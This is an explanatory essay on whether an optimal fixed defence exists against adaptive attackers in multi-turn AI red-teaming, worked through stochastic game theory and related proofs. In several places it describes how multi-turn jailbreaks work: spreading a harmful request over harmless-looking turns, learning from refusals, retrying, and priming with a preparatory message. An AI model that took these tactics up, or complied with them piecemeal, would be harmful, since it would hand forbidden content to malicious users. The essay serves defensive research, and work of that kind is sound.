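# Does an optimal fixed defence exist against adaptive attackers in multi-turn AI red-teaming?

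## The question and the ideas it rests on

Red-teaming is the practice of deliberately attacking a system to find its weaknesses. In artificial intelligence, the system is usually a large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots and coding assistants, and the attack is usually text. NIST, the US standards agency, defines *artificial intelligence red-teaming* in its glossary as organised testing for weak points in an AI system, often under controlled conditions and with the help of its developers. Red teams often search for inputs that induce undesirable behaviour, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). Researchers call an input a jailbreak when it makes a model produce something its developer meant it to refuse.

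Developers defend a model by training it further, giving it standing instructions, and adding separate filters that screen messages and replies. The model and any filters together form the defender, which chooses the reply at each turn. An adaptive attacker knows the defence, or learns it by probing, and chooses each message based on earlier replies.

Before releasing a defence, a developer would like to know whether an optimal one exists, meaning a fixed rule for replying whose worst result over all attackers is at least as good as any other rule's. In *Optimal deterministic stationary strategies in perfect-information stochastic games with global preferences*, Gimbert and Zielonka (2016) proved that in a broad class of two-player games, both players have optimal strategies that use no randomness and no memory beyond the current state, provided that the matching one-player problems have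 such strategies. One-player problems are usually much easier to analyse. The theorem applies to a chatbot under attack only if the conversation belongs to this class of games, and there are reasons to doubt that it does.

### Why several turns help an attacker

A single message has to contain the whole request, so a malicious purpose tends to show. Guo, Li and colleagues (2025) point out in *MTSA* that a user can obscure that purpose over several rounds, and the model may produce the harmful content bit by bit. La Malfa, Cohen and colleagues (2026) make this idea precise in *Reflections and Fragments* by defining two tests for harm, one applied to a message and its reply in isolation and the other to the full transcript of the conversation. A "mosaic" attack is a transcript in which every turn passes the first test but the whole fails the second. The turns need not escalate, because the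 harm lies in how they combine.

The attacker also gains from feedback. In a one-message attack, most of the skill goes into wording the message. With more turns, success depends on a series of decisions, which *MT-JailBench* (Zhang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) lists as what to send, how to use the replies so far, when to retry, when to change direction and when to stop. The attacker can learn from refusals too. These advantages show up in tests. *MultiBreak* (2026) records increases in success of up to 44.8% when conversations ran to six turns, for the kinds of request that single messages had least often obtained.

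Some of the gain comes from more search. When Zhang and colleagues gave five attack methods the same number of turns, retries and sampled strategies, several lost much of their apparent advantage. An attack success rate, the share of attempts that obtain the forbidden result, therefore means little unless we know how much search the attack was allowed.

### A conversation as a stochastic game

*Stochastic Games* (Shapley, 1953) introduced the model this question needs. As Kohlberg and Neyman (2015) describe it, the game is in one of finitely many states at each stage, and each player chooses an action from a finite set. The state and the actions determine each player's payoff and the probabilities of the next state. The game is zero-sum if one player's gain is always the other's loss. La Malfa and colleagues score safety as a zero-sum game, in which the defender receives −1 if the finished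 transcript is harmful and 0 otherwise, and the attacker receives the opposite. The defender's expected payoff is therefore minus the probability of a harmful transcript.

In a game of perfect information, the players move one at a time, and both know the current state and all earlier moves. Raghavan's *Finite-Step Algorithms for Single-Controller and Perfect Information Stochastic Games* treats this as a special case of Shapley's model in which, at every state, one of the players has only one available action. If that is the same player in every state, only the other player has decisions to make, and the game becomes a Markov decision process (MDP). A player also faces an MDP whenever the opponent's behaviour depends only on the state and never changes. The opponent's actions then have known probabilities, and the player's best reply is the solution to the MDP.

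Gimbert and Zielonka define a strategy as a rule that assigns a probability to each available action after every possible history. A strategy is deterministic if it always puts the whole probability on one action, and stationary if the probabilities depend only on the current state. A strategy can have either property without the other. For example, a defender that refuses one borderline request in three at random has a stationary strategy that isn't deterministic. Refusing after the third borderline request in a conversation is deterministic, but it isn't stationary because the defender has to count the requests.

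Whether a defence counts as stationary depends on how the modeller defines the state. If the state is only the latest message, a stationary defence has no memory of earlier ones. Guo and colleagues instead define the state as the whole dialogue so far and the action as the reply. Any rule that bases the reply on the transcript is then stationary, so the requirement excludes almost nothing, but the number of states becomes enormous.

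A defence is "fixed" if its rule for responding stays the same. The rule can take the conversation into account and can include randomness, so the defence need not give the same answer every time.

### Who commits first

The lower value of the game is the best result the defender can guarantee when it chooses its rule first and the attacker then picks the most damaging response. The upper value is the result when the attacker commits first and the defender responds, and it is never worse for the defender than the lower value. Gimbert (2011), in the lecture slides *Stochastic Games*, introduces the two values by asking who should choose his strategy first. When the two values are equal, the order makes no difference, and that shared number is called the value of the game.

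Zielonka (2010), in *Playing in stochastic environment*, states the condition for optimal strategies as a pair of inequalities. Write E(D, A) for the defender's expected payoff when defence D meets attacker A. A defence D₀ and an attacker A₀ are optimal, and v is the value, if

E(D₀, A) ≥ v ≥ E(D, A₀)

for every attacker A and every defence D. The left half is a promise about the defence: whatever the attacker does, the defender gets at least v. The right half shows that nobody can promise more, since A₀ holds every defence to v or less. A defence that satisfies the left half is minimax-optimal, and it keeps its guarantee even if the attacker has read it line by line.

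That last property is the one a developer needs, because the developer releases the defence first and attackers can then study it for as long as they like. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) therefore argue in *The Attacker Moves Second* that a defence should be tested against the strongest possible attacker, one who adapts to its design and has no artificial limit on computing power. They take the principle from cryptography, where Auguste Kerckhoffs argued in 1883 that a system should stay secure even when the enemy knows how it works. They would accept a defence that takes more computation to break than current technology can deliver, but not one that a cluster of processors could break in a day.

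Security researchers call a game with this order of commitment a Stackelberg game. In *Game-Theoretic Modeling of Stealthy Intrusion Defense against MDP-Based Attackers* (2026), a defender of a computer network chooses which points to protect so as to minimise the attacker's best chance of success, and the attacker observes the choice and solves an MDP for the best route past it. *Incentive-Aware AI Safety via Strategic Resource Allocation* (2026) describes security games in which the attacker observes a possibly randomised strategy and then selects a target; planners have used such models for patrols at Los Angeles International Airport. An attacker who knows a randomised strategy may still not know its outcome. For example, an intruder at the airport might learn the odds of meeting a patrol at each gate but not where the patrol will be on a given night.

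The order of commitment differs from the order of moves. Within each turn, the attacker writes a message and the defender then replies, as in *MAGIC* (2026). But the defender commits first, because releasing a fixed defence commits the defender to the whole rule for replying, including replies to messages nobody has written yet. In *Toward a Dynamic Stackelberg Game-Theoretic Framework for Agentic AI Defense* (2025), the defender also commits first, but only to one reply at a time, which the attacker reads before writing the next message.

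### Why a value may require a coin

A small example from Gimbert's slides shows why randomness is useful. The defender picks a row and the attacker picks a column, without seeing each other's choice. The entry where the row and column meet is the defender's payoff. The labels are only illustrative.

| | Attack L | Attack R |
|---|---|---|
| Defence T | 2 | −1 |
| Defence B | 0 | 1 |

A defender that always plays T can get as little as −1, and one that always plays B can get as little as 0, so the best guarantee without randomness is 0. If the defender instead plays T with probability 1/4 and B with probability 3/4, it expects 2 × 1/4 + 0 × 3/4 = 1/2 against L and −1 × 1/4 + 1 × 3/4 = 1/2 against R, so the attacker gains nothing from knowing these odds. An attacker who plays L and R with equal probability holds the defender to an expected 1/2 in either row. The value of the game is therefore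 1/2, and the defender can guarantee it only by randomising.

The same table gives different results depending on what each player sees before choosing. If the attacker sees the row first, randomness no longer helps and the defender can secure only 0. If the defender sees the column first, it answers L with T and R with B, so the attacker does best to choose R, which leaves the defender with 1. Neither version requires randomising, because the player who moves second sees the other's choice. Gimbert notes that, in perfect-information games more generally, deterministic strategies are enough to get as close to the value as one likes. A chatbot seems only partly like the defender who sees the column first, because it reads each message before replying but doesn't see the purpose behind it.

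### Four questions that are easy to confuse

"Is there an optimal defence?" can mean at least four things: whether optimal strategies exist, how much memory they need, whether values can be computed and, for a deployed system, whether the guarantee is useful. Gimbert's slides list the first three as separate problems.

**Existence.** A game can have a value that no strategy attains. Zielonka points out that a theorem by the logician Donald Martin guarantees every state a value for a very wide range of payoffs, but does not guarantee optimal strategies. For example, suppose a single player can stop at any turn n and collect 1 − 1/n, or never stop and collect nothing. Waiting one more turn always yields more, so the player can get as close to 1 as they like but never reach it. A near-optimal defence might do just as well in practice, but a theorem about optimal strategies is no help in such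 a game.

**Form.** An optimal or near-optimal strategy may need memory. In the Big Match, a game that Gimbert's slides also work through, one player predicts each day whether the other will choose A or B, and earns a point for each correct prediction. The first time the predictor says B, that day's result repeats for ever. If the payoff is the long-run average, every stationary strategy guarantees only 0. A predictor who says B with some fixed positive probability scores 0 in the long run against an opponent who always plays A, and a predictor who never says B scores 0 against one who always plays B. David Blackwell and Thomas Ferguson showed in 1968 that a predictor who adjusts the odds of saying B to the score so far can guarantee K/(2(K + 1)) for any whole number K, which approaches 1/2 as K grows. Gimbert and Zielonka's theorem does not cover this game, because the players choose simultaneously.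 If rewards are instead discounted by a constant factor each day, stationary optimal strategies do exist, though they involve randomness.

**Computation.** If a finite game has a deterministic stationary optimum, a computer can in principle find it by checking every candidate, because there are only finitely many. This is of little practical help when the states are transcripts. In a toy chatbot with ten possible messages, ten possible replies and five turns, the defender faces 10 + 10³ + 10⁵ + 10⁷ + 10⁹ situations, a little over a billion. The number of deterministic rules for handling them has more than a billion digits. There are better methods than listing every rule, but real chatbots also have far more than ten possible messages and replies.

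An optimal defence may still not be worth using. If the value of a game is a 90% chance of harm, a defence that achieves it is optimal, but nobody should deploy it. A defence can also get a perfect safety score and be worthless to users. *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (2025) proves that an equilibrium defender is always safe by comparing it with a defender that refuses everything. If some prompt could beat the equilibrium defender, an attacker could send that prompt every time. The defender would then do better by refusing everything, so it would not be at equilibrium. The argument is sound, but it relies on a safety score that doesn't measure usefulness. La Malfa and colleagues explicitly note that where refusing is always safe and only safety counts, refusing every request is an optimal strategy, even though it doesn't benefit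 honest users.

### The assumptions under test and the evidence about them

Perfect information is the more obviously doubtful assumption. In the notation of Guo and colleagues, the attacker's state includes the goal of the attack and the defender's state does not, so the two sides do not see the same game position. Retries increase this difference in information. In the attacks that Zhang and colleagues study, the attacker can return to an earlier point in the conversation and still remember the failed attempt, but the model then responds to a transcript that no longer contains it.

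Gimbert and Zielonka also require fixed payoffs, meaning that one player has a settled ranking of outcomes and the other has its exact reverse. Their theorem allows a wide range of rankings, including ones that do not come from numbers. But a developer wants both safety and helpfulness, which La Malfa and colleagues score separately, and honest users are not the defender's opponents. What counts as harmful can also change. When Zhang and colleagues scored the same attack outputs with different automated judges, measured success changed substantially.

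Several kinds of evidence bear on whether the result still holds when these assumptions are relaxed. A theorem that reduces a two-player game to a one-player problem can settle both whether an optimal defence exists and what form it takes, but only for games that meet its conditions. Proofs about simplified conversations show how the answer changes when the defender sees everything, cannot see intent, or forgets part of the record. They apply to a real chatbot only as far as the simplification fits. Proofs about payoffs do the same for competing or shifting aims. An impossibility proof can rule out a guarantee for a whole class of defences, though it need not show how often the bad case arises in practice. Training experiments, in which an attacker and a defender learn against each other, show what present methods can find, but a defence that holds against its training partner may still fail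 against an unfamiliar attacker. In tests of released defences, one successful attack proves that a defence cannot promise complete safety. A failed search proves much less, since red teams sometimes miss vulnerabilities, as *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) acknowledges.

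## The theorem that reduces two players to one

### From discounted payoffs to a general theorem

Shapley's 1953 paper proved the kind of result a developer would like. Both players have optimal stationary strategies when payoffs are discounted, meaning that a reward counts for less the later it arrives. According to *On the complexity of computing Markov perfect equilibrium in general-sum stochastic games*, the players in his games choose simultaneously, so these strategies may have to randomise. In games of perfect information, the same method gives deterministic strategies.

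The method starts with any guess at the value of every state and updates the guesses in rounds. In each round, it replaces the guess for a state with the best total that the player in charge of that state can reach by choosing an action, where the total is the immediate reward plus the discounted guess for the next state. With a discount factor of 0.9, each round shrinks the largest error to at most nine tenths of its former size, so 22 rounds cut it by at least a factor of ten, and the guesses converge to a single set of values. At each state, the player then picks an action that attains the best total, so the choice depends only on the state.

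Gillette introduced the average payoff, the long-run mean reward per step, in 1957. Shapley's argument fails for it because the discount factor is effectively 1 and the errors no longer shrink. As Gimbert and Kelmendi (2014) recount in *Submixing and Shift-Invariant Stochastic Games*, Gillette's proof that both players have optimal deterministic stationary strategies relied on a variant of a theorem by Hardy and Littlewood, which Liggett and Lippman found to be false in 1969. They proved the result instead by using strategies that stay optimal for every discount factor close enough to 1. In modern terms, the repaired result is that every finite perfect-information game with average payoffs has a value, and both players have optimal deterministic stationary strategies (Bakshi and Sinha, 2023, *On Zero-Sum Two Person Perfect Information Stochastic Games*).

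Derman had proved the one-player version in 1962. For parity payoffs, which computer scientists use to express logical requirements on a system, the one-player proof also came first, in 1990, and two-player proofs followed more than a decade later. Each payoff had its own proof, and adding the second player was often the hard part.

Gimbert and Zielonka made that second step automatic, first in 2005 for games without chance. Kozachinskiy (2021), in *One-to-Two-Player Lifting for Mildly Growing Memory*, explains why this saves so much work. With one player and no chance, a deterministic stationary strategy traces a path that leads to a cycle and then repeats it forever. One can often find the best such path by simple reasoning about the graph, whereas the earlier two-player proofs were much harder.

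The version for stochastic games followed in 2009 as *Pure and Stationary Optimal Strategies in Perfect-Information Stochastic Games with Global Preferences*, and the 2016 text is a later version of it. *Arena-Independent Finite-Memory Determinacy in Stochastic Games* (Bouyer, Oualhadj and colleagues, 2021) still listed the 2009 manuscript as unpublished, but proved a more general theorem that includes the manuscript's result. The full version of that paper also has the original case as a separate lemma, so the result doesn't depend on one manuscript.

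### What the theorem requires

Gimbert and Zielonka state the one-to-two theorem for a class of games rather than for a single game. The hypotheses are as follows.

- Every game in the class has finitely many states and finitely many actions.
- The games have perfect information, so one player controls each state.
- The players care only about the sequence of rewards. One of them ranks the possible outcomes, which are probability distributions over endless reward sequences, and the other has the reverse ranking. The ranking must be transitive, but it may leave some pairs of outcomes uncompared.
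- The players are free to use any deterministic stationary strategy.
- The class is closed under subgames: deleting actions from a game, while leaving at least one in every state, gives another game in the class.
- The class is closed under splits. A split adds to the state a record of the last action chosen at one particular state.
- In every one-player game in the class, the player has an optimal deterministic stationary strategy.

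The conclusion is that both players have optimal deterministic stationary strategies in every two-player game in the class.

The closure conditions are easy to satisfy. The class of all perfect-information games with a given payoff satisfies them, and so does the class of all such games without chance. Gimbert and Zielonka also mention games in which play can stay in a state but never return to one it has left. A conversation is a game of this type if its state is the whole transcript, because the transcript only grows.

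Finiteness holds for a chatbot if conversations have a maximum length, since there are then only finitely many transcripts. Without a maximum, the theorem doesn't apply, and the question requires separate work on infinite games, such as *Strategy Complexity of Reachability in Countable Stochastic 2-Player Games*. A game with finitely many states can still lack an optimal strategy. The earlier example of a player who always gains by waiting one more turn needs only two states if the payoff counts the turns. The last hypothesis excludes this example because its single player has no optimal strategy.

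Theorem 4 in the 2016 text, Gimbert and Zielonka's simplified version of the theorem, appears narrower than they intended. As printed, it assumes optimal strategies in every "deterministic" one-player game and concludes that they exist in every "deterministic" two-player game. The word "deterministic" seems to have been carried over by mistake from Theorem 3, the companion result for games without chance. Gimbert and Zielonka state the result for stochastic games in their introduction, describe Theorem 4 as covering the full class of stochastic games, and derive it by applying the general result, Theorem 9, to all perfect-information games with a given ranking. Dantam and Mayr (2026) likewise restate Theorem 9 for MDPs and stochastic games in *Mean-Payoff-Parity and Lifting Strategies from MDPs to 2-Player Stochastic Games*.

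Both halves of the sentence need correcting. Deleting "deterministic" from the conclusion alone would make the theorem false, because for some payoffs stationary strategies are good enough in every game without chance but not in every game with chance.

### How the proof works

The proof is by induction on the number of spare actions in the game, meaning the actions at each state beyond the first. If there are none, neither player has a choice and the theorem holds trivially. If only one player has spare actions, the theorem follows from the hypothesis about one-player games. For the remaining case, suppose that both players have spare actions and that the theorem holds for every game in the class with fewer spare actions in total.

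We pick a state where the defender has a choice. For example, a borderline request has just arrived, and the defender can either answer or refuse. We split the game at this state by making two copies of every other state, one tagged "answered" and one tagged "refused". The tag records what the defender did on the last visit to the borderline state, and it can change only there. The rewards don't change, so every conversation is worth the same in the split game as in the original.

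Next, consider two smaller games, one in which the defender must always answer at the borderline state and one in which it must always refuse there. Both have fewer spare actions than the original game, so by the induction hypothesis each has a pair of optimal deterministic stationary strategies. The proof combines these into strategies for the split game.

1. The attacker looks at the tag. In states with the tag "answered", it plays its optimal strategy from the always-answer game, and in states with the tag "refused", its optimal strategy from the always-refuse game.
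2. With the attacker's behaviour fixed, only the defender has choices left, so the split game has become a one-player game. By hypothesis, the defender has an optimal deterministic stationary strategy in it. Such a strategy does the same thing on every visit to the borderline state. Suppose that it refuses.
3. The defender keeps only that one decision. Everywhere else, it follows its optimal strategy from the always-refuse game.

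These two strategies are optimal for any conversation that starts with the tag "refused". If the defender follows step 3, the tag never changes, so play stays inside the always-refuse game, where the defender's strategy is optimal. If the attacker follows step 1, the defender's best reply is the one from step 2. That reply also always refuses, so play again stays inside the always-refuse game, where the attacker's strategy ensures that the defender can do no better than that game's value.

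The last step is to carry the strategies back to the original game, which has no tags. The defender always refuses at the borderline state, so the tag would never change, and the defender's strategy is stationary in the original game too. The attacker's strategy isn't, because the attacker has to remember what the defender last did at the borderline state. Gimbert and Zielonka therefore repeat the argument from a state where the attacker has a choice, which gives a stationary strategy for the attacker. In a zero-sum game, any optimal strategy for one player forms an optimal pair with any optimal strategy for the other, so the two stationary strategies form an optimal pair.

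### Why both one-player problems matter

Step 2 of the proof uses the defender's one-player problem, so checking only the attacker's problem, the MDP that a red team faces when the defence is stationary, is not enough. If the defender's best reply in its own problem were to answer sometimes and refuse at other times, the tag would keep changing, and neither of the smaller games would describe the play.

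The developer also has to check the attacker's problem, not just the defender's. Step 1 fixes the attacker by leaving it a single action in each tagged state, which requires the attacker to have a deterministic stationary optimum in the smaller games. If the attacker used memory, the defender's best reply might depend on what the attacker remembers as well as on the state.

The hypothesis also covers every one-player game in the class, so applying the theorem requires a proof that the payoff allows simple optimal strategies in all of them. Finding the best attack on one released defence solves only one of these games.

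### Payoffs that qualify

Gimbert, in *Pure stationary optimal strategies in Markov decision processes*, showed that a player who wants a high payoff has an optimal deterministic stationary strategy in every MDP if the payoff has two properties. The first is prefix-independence, which means that removing any finite opening from a play leaves its payoff unchanged. The second is submixing, which means that if we interleave two endless plays to make a third, the third's payoff is no higher than the better of the two. The player then has nothing to gain by alternating between two ways of playing. If the payoff and its negative both have these properties, the one-to-two theorem extends the result to two players.

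The average payoff is submixing because the running average of the interleaved play is a weighted mean of the running averages of its two parts, so it can't exceed the larger one. Running averages need not converge, so the payoff is defined as their upper limit. Negating it for the minimising player gives a lower limit, which is not submixing. Gimbert and Zielonka resolve this by pointing out that the running averages do converge, with probability 1, under deterministic stationary strategies. The two limits then agree, and a strategy that is optimal for one is optimal for the other.

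In a parity game, every state has a whole number called its priority, and the winner depends on whether the highest priority that occurs infinitely often is odd or even. When we interleave two plays, the highest priority that occurs infinitely often in the combined play is the higher of the two plays' values. So whichever player wins the combined play also wins at least one of the original plays.

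Discounted payoffs are not prefix-independent, because the opening rewards count the most. They still qualify, either by Shapley's argument or by treating the discount as a chance that the game stops at each step. Gimbert and Kelmendi use the second method to convert discounted games into average-payoff games.

| Payoff | What decides the result | Are deterministic stationary strategies enough for both players? |
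|---|---|---|
| Discounted | Sum of rewards, with later ones counting less | Yes |
| Average | Long-run mean reward per step | Yes |
| Parity | Whether the highest priority that recurs for ever is odd or even | Yes |
| Peak or trough | Highest or lowest reward that recurs for ever | Yes |
| Weak parity | Whether the highest priority that ever occurs is odd or even | Only in games without chance |
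| Discounted target | Probability that the discounted sum is at least zero | Only in games without chance |

The last row shows a difficulty for anyone who wants to keep total harm within a limit. Maximising the expected discounted sum is easy in the sense of the theorem. But Bouyer and colleagues report that, for maximising the probability that the sum stays above a threshold, no single finite memory is enough in all games with chance.

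The theorem does apply to a developer who cares only about harm. Every harmful conversation can be modelled as moving to a final state with a payoff of −1 at every step from then on, while all other states have a payoff of 0. The expected average payoff is then minus the probability of harm, which is how La Malfa and colleagues score safety. Because the theorem covers average payoffs, an optimal deterministic stationary defence exists, provided that the defender sees the state.

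### A game in which trying exactly once is best

Weak parity fails in a small game that Florian Horn showed to Gimbert and Zielonka. The game's single player can either try or idle at one recurring state. Trying produces a good event or a bad event, each with probability 1/2, and idling produces neither. The player wins if the good event happens at least once and the bad event never happens.

The best plan is to try once and then idle, which wins with probability 1/2. A second attempt can't help, because after the good event it only risks the bad one, and after the bad event the game is already lost.

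No stationary strategy can carry out this plan, because the player is in the same state before and after the attempt. If the player always idles, the good event never happens. If the player tries with some fixed positive probability on each visit, then with probability 1 they will try infinitely many times, and the chance of avoiding the bad event through n attempts is 1/2ⁿ, which goes to zero. Every stationary strategy, randomised or not, therefore wins with probability 0.

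The difficulty arises only when chance is involved. Without chance, trying either always leads to the good event, so the player can try forever, or always leads to the bad event, so the player can't win by trying. The correction to Theorem 4 therefore has to cover the hypothesis as well as the conclusion.

The objective "help at least once and never cause harm" has the same structure. Suppose that a chatbot keeps receiving borderline requests and that each answer is equally likely to help or to do harm. A filter that applies a fixed rule to each request in isolation either refuses them all or eventually allows a harmful answer. With one bit of memory, the filter can allow an answer to the first borderline request and refuse all later ones. This rule is deterministic and meets the objective half the time.

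The result of exactly 0 depends on the game lasting forever. If a conversation contains T borderline requests and the filter answers each with probability p, the filter succeeds with probability (1 − p/2)ᵀ − (1 − p)ᵀ. The first term is the chance that nothing harmful happens, and subtracting the second removes the cases in which the filter never answered. With five requests, the filter does best by answering about 27% of the time, which gives it a success rate of 0.28. As the number of requests grows, the best success rate falls towards 1/4. In a conversation of realistic length, then, the missing bit reduces the defender's success rate by up to half.

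A defender that reads the whole transcript has the bit, since the transcript shows whether it has answered before. The counterexample therefore applies only to defences that see just the latest message or a summary that omits this fact. Few developers would be satisfied with helping only once. They would more naturally aim to help as much as possible while keeping the probability of harm below a limit. This problem is a constrained MDP, in which an optimal strategy may also have to randomise.

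### When only the defender's strategy has to be simple

The one-to-two theorem gives both players simple strategies, but a developer doesn't need the attacker's optimal strategy to be simple. Gimbert and Kelmendi prove that if the payoff is bounded, prefix-independent and submixing, the player who wants to maximise it has an optimal deterministic stationary strategy in every finite perfect-information stochastic game, however complicated the opponent's best strategy may be. Applying their theorem requires checking only these three properties of the payoff, without analysing any one-player games.

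Their proof also removes actions one state at a time. At a state where the defender has at least two actions, it divides them into two groups. Each group gives a smaller game in which the defender may use only that group's actions at that state. The attacker prepares a nearly optimal strategy for each smaller game and keeps a separate record of the play in each, switching between them according to the defender's latest choice at that state. If the defender eventually settles in one game, it gets at most slightly more than that game's value. If it switches forever, the play is a mixture of two endless plays, and because the payoff is submixing, the defender gets no more from the mixture than from the better of the two plays. The defender can therefore discard the worse group of actions without loss. Repeating this leaves one action in every state.

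The attacker's two strategies must stay nearly optimal after any history, because play in one game can stop and resume later. Gimbert and Kelmendi spend much of their paper proving that such strategies exist whenever the payoff is prefix-independent.

The attacker can need far more memory than the defender. Suppose the defender succeeds if at least one of several long-run average scores is zero or higher. This payoff is submixing, so the defender needs no memory, but the attacker has to push every score below zero and must remember which ones it still has to lower. In a more extreme example, the attacker repeatedly writes a or b and wins only if both letters recur forever and the runs of a's between b's grow without limit. The attacker then has to keep an ever longer count. A deterministic strategy with finite memory fails because it eventually repeats the same pattern, and flipping the same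 coin each time fails because it keeps producing short runs. This payoff is also prefix-independent and submixing, so the defender has an optimal stationary strategy in every game that uses it.

In *Perfect-Information Stochastic Games with Generalized Mean-Payoff Objectives* (2016), Chatterjee and Doyen use the same result, stated in terms of the opponent's objective. A player has an optimal stationary strategy if the opponent's objective is prefix-independent and any mixture of two plays the opponent wins is also a win for the opponent. An attacker who needs several long-run averages to be high at once is such an opponent.

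The theorem doesn't guarantee an optimal fixed defence for a defender who needs several averages to be high at once. If one play does well only on the first score and another only on the second, each loses, but a mixture of the two can win. The payoff therefore isn't submixing, and the defender can sometimes do better by alternating.

### Defences with a fixed amount of memory

One bit of memory fixed the try-once game, and Bouyer and colleagues have a general theorem about when finite memory is enough for optimal play. Their memory is a finite machine that updates its internal state as it reads each reward. The same machine must work in every game with the given payoff, however large the game is. If the defender can play optimally with one such machine in all its one-player games, and the attacker can do so with another in all of its own, then both can play optimally in every two-player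 game by running the two machines side by side. If the defender's machine has three states and the attacker's has four, the combined machine has at most twelve. The one-to-two theorem is the special case in which each machine has only one state and so remembers nothing.

*Games Where You Can Play Optimally with Arena-Independent Finite Memory* (2020) contains the result for games without chance, and Bouyer and colleagues extended it to stochastic games the following year. Their strategies are also optimal from every later point in the game, including points the players reach only by mistake.

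For weak parity, the player only needs to remember the highest priority seen so far. In the try-once game, we can give idling priority 0, the good event priority 1 and the bad event priority 2. The player then tries while the highest priority seen is 0, idles when it is 1, and may do anything when it is 2.

The theorem depends on one machine working in every game. Kozachinskiy describes a payoff, due to Bouyer and co-authors, for which finite memory is enough in every one-player game but not in a certain two-player game with two states. In the one-player games, the memory needed grows with the size of the game. For games without chance, Kozachinskiy then worked out how fast this memory can grow before finite memory stops being enough in two-player games. If the memory needed in one-player games with n states grows like the square root of n, the bound for two-player games grows like n. If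 it grows like n to the power 3/4, the bound grows like n³. But for one payoff, 2n + 2 memory states are enough in one-player games, while some two-player game requires infinite memory. Kozachinskiy knew of no payoff in the literature that his theorem covers and the fixed-machine theorem doesn't.

A theorem by Gimbert and Kelmendi allows the memory to depend on the game but restricts the payoff. As Dantam and Mayr state it, the payoff must be prefix-independent, and mixing two plays must never give less than the worse of them. Under these conditions, if finite memory is enough for the defender in every MDP, it is also enough in every two-player game.

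In the construction, the defender prepares an optimal reply to each deterministic stationary attacker. It remembers the attacker's last action at each of the attacker's states and uses the reply that is optimal if the attacker always repeats those actions.

With ten attacker states and two actions at each, the defender must prepare for 1,024 attackers. This takes ten bits of memory if the replies to those attackers need none of their own, and 10 + 1,024 × 3 = 3,082 bits if each reply needs three. For a chatbot whose attacker states are transcripts, the theorem proves that a finite memory is enough but gives no practical way to build the defence.

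Gimbert and Kelmendi had suggested that the defender needs no extra memory when the replies need none, because the one-to-two theorem would then apply. Dantam and Mayr show that this is right only if the replies are deterministic. They construct games without chance in which the defender must keep 2k long-run averages above zero. In every MDP with this objective, a randomised strategy without memory is optimal. In the two-player games, however, the defender needs at least 2ᵏ memory states, or 1,024 for 20 averages, even if it randomises and hides its memory from the attacker.

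Randomisation can still save a lot of memory for some objectives. Dantam and Mayr also study a defender who must keep one average above zero while meeting a parity requirement. In MDPs, deterministic strategies for this objective need exponentially many memory states, while randomised ones need no memory. In two-player games, the randomised defender needs as many memory states as there are even priorities. If the average only has to be zero or more, however, optimal play can require infinite memory even for a single player.

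Their strongest counterexample is a prefix-independent objective for which both players have optimal randomised stationary strategies in every MDP, but the maximising player needs infinite memory to play optimally in some two-player games without chance. The one-to-two theorem therefore fails without the word "deterministic" in its hypothesis. Chatbots commonly choose their words partly at random, so a developer who found an optimal randomised stationary defence for every one-player problem could not conclude that one exists against an adaptive attacker.

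## Two other ways to turn the game into a one-player problem

The one-to-two theorem starts from proofs about every one-player game in a class. A developer with one particular chatbot can instead try to remove a player from that chatbot's game directly. One way is to fix the defence, so that only the attacker has choices to make. The other is to treat the attacker as part of the defender's environment and plan for the worst case.

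### Fixing the defence

An attacker faces an MDP when the defence is stationary. If a chatbot bases its replies on the transcript, the states are transcripts and the actions are the attacker's messages. If both sets are finite and the payoff is discounted or average, the attacker has an optimal policy that is deterministic and stationary.

A small example shows how to solve it. Suppose the attacker has two messages left and a direct request succeeds 10% of the time. A preparatory message obtains nothing by itself, but half the time the model accepts its premise, which raises the request's chance of success to 40%. The attacker works backwards from the last message, which should be the request. Asking twice succeeds with probability 1 − 0.9² = 19%, while preparing and then asking succeeds with probability 0.5 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 25%, so the best first message is the preparatory one.

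McMahan, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Optimal Attack and Defense for Reinforcement Learning*, proved a general version of this reduction. Reinforcement learning trains a program by trial and error, using rewards. The attacker can change the true state, what the program observes, the action it takes or the reward it receives, each within a set of permitted changes. These opportunities come one after another within each time step, so the attacker's state has to include what has already happened in that step. With this addition, the attacker faces an ordinary MDP and has an optimal deterministic stationary attack. If the program has a finite memory, the attacker's state must also include the contents of that memory.

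The attacker doesn't need to know the model's reply probabilities. A reinforcement learning algorithm can estimate the value of each message from repeated conversations with the same released model. McMahan and colleagues point out that any standard algorithm works, because interacting with the victim is the same as interacting with the MDP. The number of conversations needed grows only polynomially with the size of the MDP, but the MDP is enormous when its states are transcripts. A real trained attacker therefore finds good attacks without any guarantee that they are the best. If it succeeds 30% of the time, the best attack succeeds at least that often.

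Even a perfect solution to the attacker's MDP would evaluate only the defence that the developer released. To find an optimal defence, the developer would have to compare it with every other defence. In the earlier table, a developer who solved the attacker's problem only for T and B would choose B and miss the mixture that guarantees 1/2.

Finding the best attack on an optimal defence also doesn't prove that the defence is optimal. Always playing L is a best response to that mixture, but a defender who knew the attacker would do this could switch to T and get 2. Proving optimality requires an attack strategy against which no defence can get more than the game's value, and in this game that strategy has to be randomised. A related practical problem is that a new version of the target may have new weaknesses, so Guo and colleagues retrain their attacking model after each update to the target.

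### Treating the attacker as part of the environment

In a robust MDP, the decision maker knows only that the distribution of the next state, given state s and action a, belongs to a set P(s, a). The decision maker wants the best result that holds for every distribution in the set. *Robust dynamic programming* (Iyengar, technical report 2002, journal article 2005) describes this as a contest in which an adversary observes the policy and then chooses the most damaging distributions. A developer likewise commits to a defence before the attacker responds.

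The best guaranteed value V satisfies a max-min version of the Bellman equation, the standard equation for solving an MDP:

V(s) = max over a of { min over p in P(s, a) of Σ p(s′) [r(s, a, s′) + λV(s′)] }

Here r is the immediate reward, λ is the discount factor, and the sum runs over all next states s′. For a chatbot, s is a transcript that ends with the user's message, a is the reply, and p is the probability distribution over the user's next message. An attacker who can write anything can choose any such distribution. The defender looks for the reply whose worst continuation is least bad.

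We can solve the equation by the same repeated updating that Shapley used, because each round still shrinks the largest error by the factor λ. The defender gains nothing by randomising between replies, because the adversary can prepare the worst continuation for each reply separately. The guarantee of a mixture is therefore a weighted average of the guarantees of the individual replies. An average can't exceed its largest term, so the defender does at least as well by giving the best reply every time.

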